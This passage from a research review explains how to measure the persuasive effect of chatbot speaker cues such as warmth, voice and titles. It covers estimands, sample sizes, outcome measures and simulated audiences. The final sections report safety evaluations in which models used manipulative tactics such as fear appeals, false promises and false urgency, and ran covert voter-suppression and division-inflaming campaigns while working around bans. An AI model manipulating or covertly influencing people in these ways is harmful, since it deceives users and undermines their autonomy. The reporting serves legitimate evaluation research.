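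Consumer law covers some of the cases that Article 5 leaves out. EU rules forbid businesses to hide paid placement in search results, so a real bookshop that secretly promoted sponsored titles could be breaking the law even if no customer was seriously harmed. But a regulator would first have to find out about the promotion, and fewer than a quarter of the shoppers whose chatbot tried to persuade them without a label noticed any bias.

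## Measuring the influence of speaker cues

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a health chatbot's kindly manner makes users more likely to buy blood-sugar monitors. The regulator needs to compare its users with users of a second chatbot that gives the same reasons to buy one in a plainer manner. Comparing them with people who never used the chatbot would not separate the effect of its manner from the effect of its reasons.

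### The quantity to estimate

In a study of a speaker cue, the *estimand*, or quantity to be estimated, is the average difference between listeners' attitudes after a message with the cue and what their attitudes would be after the same message without it. In symbols, it is the average of Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), where Y(c, m) is a listener's attitude after message m, and c is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. Nobody can observe both attitudes in one person, so researchers randomly assign each listener to one version of the message and compare the two groups' average attitudes.

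In a live conversation, m doesn't stay the same. A chatbot told to be warm also uses different words, and its replies may become longer or easier to read. A user who feels at ease may then ask more questions, which bring out more arguments. If M(1) is what the warm chatbot says and M(0) is what the plain one says, comparing their users gives Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), which combines the effects of manner and content.

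In an invented example, the warm chatbot raises agreement by 9 points and the plain one by 7. The researchers then remove the friendly phrasing from the warm chatbot's transcripts and show the remaining arguments to new listeners, whose agreement rises by 6 points. The warm manner therefore adds 3 points (9 − 6), while the change in arguments that came with it subtracts 1 point (7 − 6). Comparing the two chatbots directly shows only the net gain of 2 points.

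A company choosing between two finished chatbots can use the total, but anyone who wants to know whether charm persuades people without giving them a reason needs the 3 points.

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) point out that researchers usually give a model only a paragraph or so of instructions, and that each user's replies then change what it writes next. They criticise experiments that still treat the model as one uniform stimulus. Random assignment remains valid in such experiments, and the groups' averages still show which instructions persuaded more people. But the averages can't show which of the many resulting differences in what the model wrote was responsible.

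### Ways to keep the content fixed

The most direct remedy is to write the arguments in advance, as Yazan and colleagues did for their flood-budget assistant. But an assistant with fixed arguments can't answer unexpected objections, so the results may not apply to chatbots that can. The text around the arguments can also still vary. In that study, references to people's hobbies made some of the assistant's answers longer.

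Researchers can keep the words constant by having different voices read the same text. This works well for pitch, accent and apparent gender, but less well for speed, because a listener who can't keep up with a fast voice takes in less of the argument. A warm voice and a flat one will also differ in ways other than warmth, so researchers need several of each. In a live phone call, such as those in Busby and colleagues' experiment, the voice can still change what the listener says and therefore what the AI replies.

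Researchers need to consider length because it seems to matter so much. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, analysed replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changed their mind. Of the nine features of posts and replies that they measured, reply length was the strongest predictor of success. Researchers can match lengths by padding one version or cutting the other, but padding can make an argument duller and cutting may remove reasons. Limiting length can also change something else, as when Hackenburg and colleagues both shortened and delayed the AI's replies.

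Some researchers let length vary and adjust for it statistically afterwards. This is risky in a live conversation, because length partly depends on how the conversation went. Curious users draw out longer replies and may also be more open to persuasion. If the warm chatbot has long conversations with ordinary users but the plain one has them only with curious users, comparing conversations of equal length means comparing different kinds of people. It is safer to assign reply length at random too, so that both chatbots give long replies to some people and short replies to others.

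Readability and tone also complicate comparisons between AI and human writers. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Palmer and Spirling in which AI-written political arguments were about as convincing as human ones, but easier to read and more positive in tone. If readers had preferred the AI's arguments, either difference could have been the reason.

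None of these remedies helps if a study uses only one message and that message is unusual. A friendly voice may make a talk about sleep more persuasive but a talk about taxes less so. If a cue's true effect varies between messages with a standard deviation of 3 points, a study with one message estimates the average effect with a standard error of at least 3 points, however many people take part. With 16 messages, each used both with and without the cue, the error from variation between messages falls to 3 / √16, or 0.75 points.

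*Variations of Standpoint Explicitness in Advertising* (2010) gives two examples of this approach from research on confident wording. An advertiser might say confidently that a nasal spray "always" helps, or hedge and say it helps "in most cases". Berney-Reddish and Areni compared these two kinds of wording in four texts for different products and found them equally persuasive. Hornikx, Pieper and Schellens got a similar result with eight claims about cosmetics. In 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used 56 claims on 28 topics to compare AI-written arguments with human-written ones.

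### A worked design

Following the experiments on involvement, a study could vary the speaker cue, the quality of the arguments and the listener's stake together. For example, students could hear a talk arguing that their university canteen should close at seven because late meals raise blood sugar. A warm or flat synthetic voice would read either strong or weak arguments. Half the students would believe the change would start next month, and half in ten years. The averages below are invented and show agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

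| When the canteen would change | Arguments | Warm voice | Flat voice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next month | Strong | 64 | 61 | 3 |
| Next month | Weak | 45 | 46 | −1 |
| In ten years | Strong | 57 | 52 | 5 |
| In ten years | Weak | 53 | 48 | 5 |

For students with a stake, the effect of the warm voice is the average of 3 and −1, which is 1 point. For students without a stake, it is 5 points. The interaction between voice and involvement is the difference between these effects, 4 points.

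Varying the strength of the arguments also gives some idea of how the warm voice affects students. Among students without a stake, it raises agreement by 5 points whether the arguments are strong or weak, as it would if it were a simple cue. Among students with a stake, it raises agreement by 3 points when the arguments are strong and lowers it by 1 point when they are weak. This widens the gap between strong and weak arguments from 15 points to 19, which suggests that the voice makes these students listen more closely. An experimenter who used only strong arguments would have found the increase but missed the decrease.

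Suppose the experiment had 200 students in each of the eight cells and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25. The effect of the voice at each level of involvement then has a standard error of 25 × √(2/400), or about 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 8.5 for students without a stake and −2.5 to 4.5 for those with one. The difference between the two effects, the interaction, has a standard error of 2.5 points and an interval from −0.9 to 8.9. So although only the first group's interval excludes zero, the experiment hasn't established that involvement changes the effect of the voice, let alone that the voice works only on uninvolved students. Chaiken's first experiment in 1980 had the same problem with likability.

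### How many people it takes

*Power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a true difference of 2 points, each group needs n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 4 = 2,450 people, or 4,900 in total.

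An interaction takes many more people to detect because it is a difference between two differences. Its estimate contains the random error of four averages instead of two, so the first 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting a 2-point interaction in a two-by-two design therefore takes 4,900 people per cell, or 19,600 in total. The canteen experiment would need the same total, with 2,450 students in each of its eight cells.

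Testing whether involvement changes how the voice interacts with argument quality would be even harder. Detecting a 2-point effect of that kind requires 9,800 people per cell, or 78,400 in total, slightly more than took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

Few studies of speaker cues come close to these numbers. Yazan and colleagues' confidence interval for the average effect of warmth implies that they had 80% power only for effects of about 6.6 points or more. If the standard deviation was 25 points, Busby and colleagues' 4,300 phone calls were enough to detect a difference of about 2 points between male and female voices. To detect whether that difference depended on the topic, they needed it to vary by about 4 points between topics.

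Researchers need fewer participants if they also ask for people's opinions before the message. If the ratings before and after the message correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating removes 64% of the variation in the second (0.8²), so the two-group comparison needs about 880 people per group instead of 2,450. However, some people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

Inattention has the opposite effect. If only half the listeners notice a cue, its average effect halves and the study needs four times as many people to detect it. Excluding the listeners who didn't notice the cue can undo the benefit of random assignment, as Ballot and colleagues' exclusions may have done.

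### Which outcome to measure

The easiest measure to collect is *perceived persuasiveness*, where people rate how convincing a message is. Campaign designers often use these ratings to choose between drafts. In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons of two messages and found that the higher-rated message was also the more effective one in only 58% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance.

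*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes after it. Defenders of the ratings could cite this finding, but O'Keefe replied that most such correlations compare different people's responses, while a designer needs to compare different messages.

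Students who already dislike late meals will find either version of the canteen talk convincing and agree with it, while students who love midnight pizza will do neither. This alone produces a strong correlation between perceived persuasiveness and agreement. But the warm-voiced version could still average 70 for persuasiveness and 60 for agreement, while the flat-voiced one averaged 65 and 63. A designer who relied on perceived persuasiveness would then pick the warm voice, even though the flat voice led to more agreement. Speaker cues may be especially prone to this mismatch, because a pleasant voice can easily raise people's opinion of a talk without changing their opinion of its subject.

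Attitudes are a better guide to what people will do. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares effects within 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. It concludes that the relative effectiveness of two versions is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. That supports using attitudes to rank versions of a message, but there are exceptions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, giving information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

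The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show that a model's measured influence can depend heavily on which outcome is measured. In the public policy task, people who talked to the model were more likely than those who read cards to change or strengthen their beliefs and to agree to sign a petition, but not reliably more likely to give part of a bonus to a campaign. In the investment task, they were more likely to stake a bonus on their chosen funds, but not more likely to ask for a financial adviser. In the food supplements task, the model changed some beliefs but neither kind of behaviour measured.

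A speaker cue in the control group may partly explain the weak results on supplements. The health cards appeared to contain reviews by members of a focus group, while the policy cards appeared to summarise search results and the investment cards appeared to summarise analysts' views. The health cards were unusually persuasive, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the reviews more appealing. If so, part of the difference they found between health and finance came from the cards' apparent sources.

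Decisions and actions matter more than ratings, but they carry less information about each person. If about half the people in a study choose each option, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point difference then takes 9,800 people per group, four times as many as for the rating scale. Detecting a 2-point difference in a rare action, such as donating a large sum, may take fewer people, but 2 points would be a very large effect if only 3% of people normally donate.

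Measuring persistence can require many more participants. If a 2-point effect has shrunk to 1 point a month later, detecting it takes four times as many people, and many participants won't come back. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with expert persuaders, about 40% of participants answered the later survey. Losing people at random only makes the estimate less precise, but if people annoyed by a charming chatbot are less likely to return, the effect of its charm will seem to have lasted better than it did.

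### Why later trust can't explain the change

Researchers often want to know why a cue worked as well as whether it did. A common approach is to ask people after the message how much they trusted the speaker. If a warm voice raised both trust and agreement, and the people who trusted the speaker most also agreed most, the researchers conclude that warmth worked by building trust. Statisticians call this a *mediation analysis*, with trust as the mediator.

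The conclusion doesn't follow, because the researchers randomly assigned the voice but not how much students trusted the speaker. A student who finds the argument about blood sugar convincing may decide that the speaker is honest. In Petty and colleagues' 1981 experiment, strong arguments did more than a prestigious source to make the speaker seem qualified. Some people may also tend both to trust synthetic voices and to agree with whatever they hear. Either could produce the same correlations even if trust didn't influence anyone's opinion.

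*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* examined a similar question about people's ratings of fear-based messages. In two datasets of about 200 people each, a statistical model in which the ratings influenced persuasion fitted better than one in which persuasion influenced the ratings. But when researchers measure everything at one time, such a comparison depends on the assumption that no unmeasured factor affects both the ratings and persuasion.

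If researchers ask about trust after people hear the voice but before they hear the argument, they can at least rule out the argument as the cause of that trust. Wardle and colleagues also want researchers to find out what people believe about an AI system before and during the conversation. They describe people who thought a chatbot was naive and so resisted its attempts to talk them out of conspiracy theories. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Someone who sees a cheerful chatbot this way may trust it less because of its warmth, and an average trust score would not show that.

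Asking the questions earlier still doesn't randomize trust, and it may draw attention to the speaker. A stronger test would change trust directly. Before the canteen talk, researchers could tell a random half of the students that a company selling monitors had paid for the talk. If the warm voice helped only among students who hadn't been told, trust would probably be part of the explanation, but news of the payment could also make students examine the arguments more carefully. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to use both strong and weak arguments. They would also need the larger sample, because they would be testing for an interaction.

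### Simulated audiences

Language models could make these measurements much cheaper if they reacted to messages as people do. A researcher could then describe thousands of imaginary listeners to a model and have it play each one. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested simulated jurors with emotional statements from defendants. The jurors held on to early impressions and favoured defendants they had an affinity with, much as legal psychologists have found in people. The statements could help or hurt the defendant.

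However, reproducing known patterns is easier than predicting new effects, partly because a model's training data may include the psychology papers. Chen and colleagues ran a harder test with the ChangeMyView posts. They paired 3,016 replies that had changed the poster's mind with replies to the same posts that hadn't. Eight models each played the original poster and judged whether a reply had changed the poster's view. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing.

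Predicting whether a particular person will change their mind is difficult, and a human stranger might not do much better than the models. But the models' errors were also systematic, so they did not cancel out to give the right average effect for each cue. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility, such as professional expertise or personal experience, and too little to emotional appeals. Confident wording made a reply slightly more successful with people, while inclusive words such as "we" made it less successful with the models. Neither had a reliable effect on the other group.

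A simulated audience could therefore overstate the effect of a physician's title and miss the effect of a confident style. Nahar and colleagues found a different mismatch, in which labels that made people too generous towards flawed arguments hardly affected three models. Using several models together may not help much, because Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with the posters. Every model was also harder to persuade when told to predict the poster's reaction as an observer than when told to play the poster.

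Simulated users can also distort an experiment by changing how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

Models are more useful for examining messages than for replacing listeners. Akbulut and colleagues used a model to identify eight manipulative tactics in real conversations, after checking its judgements against 5,401 human annotations. A researcher could similarly use a model to check whether the warm and plain versions of a chatbot made the same claims across thousands of conversations, which would take people a long time. This works because people can verify a sample of the model's answers against the transcripts, but they can't use transcripts to verify its predictions about whether a listener would have changed her mind.

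### How developers and public institutes test persuasion

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four severe risks the company tests for, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind (2026) is concerned that someone could misuse a model to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that lead to severe harm. The company says it bases its model testing on the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

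Those experiments have real participants, a control group and several kinds of outcome, so they are well suited to measuring how much a model changes people's minds. They also tested one version of the model that had only a hidden goal and another that was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the policy conversations, 8.8% of the first version's replies and 30.3% of the second's contained such a tactic, but the two versions usually changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally.

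None of the eight tactics is a speaker cue such as a title, a voice or a friendly manner. The conversations were in text, and Akbulut and colleagues leave audio and video to future research. They asked people how knowledgeable and objective the model seemed, but only after the conversation, so their results can't show whether the model would have been less persuasive if it had seemed less expert.

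Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test that uses simulated people instead. A model runs covert influence campaigns lasting several weeks on simulated social media, creating accounts and working around bans. One campaign tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and the other to inflame social divisions. Anthropic removed much of the model's safety training for the test because the normal versions refuse to take part.

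Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two campaigns. Those scores fall in the range for Anthropic's higher risk level, which is for models that can run deceptive campaigns with less than 10% human oversight, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test can no longer distinguish between very capable models and partly because Claude played the targets. Only tests with people can show whether someone comes to trust the model or keeps a new belief. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Mythos 5.1 on the same kind of test.

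The model in such a campaign can invent any speakers, but the test doesn't randomly assign their apparent expertise or charm. So a high score could come from good planning, many accounts or convincing characters.

Public institutes also study persuasion. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of risk. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute worked on the 2025 experiments with nearly 77,000 people. None of those experiments varied the speaker's manner while keeping the arguments the same.

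Google DeepMind's design would be the easiest to extend to speaker cues. The researchers could write one set of arguments for each topic and have different synthetic voices read them, or introduce the model as a doctor to some people and as a general assistant to others. If the 10,101 participants were spread evenly, each of the three subject areas had about 1,100 people per group across the three countries. With groups of that size and a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers could detect a cue effect of about 3 points on a rating scale. They could detect an interaction between the cue and involvement only if it was about 6 points with two groups, or a little over 4 with four groups of the same size.
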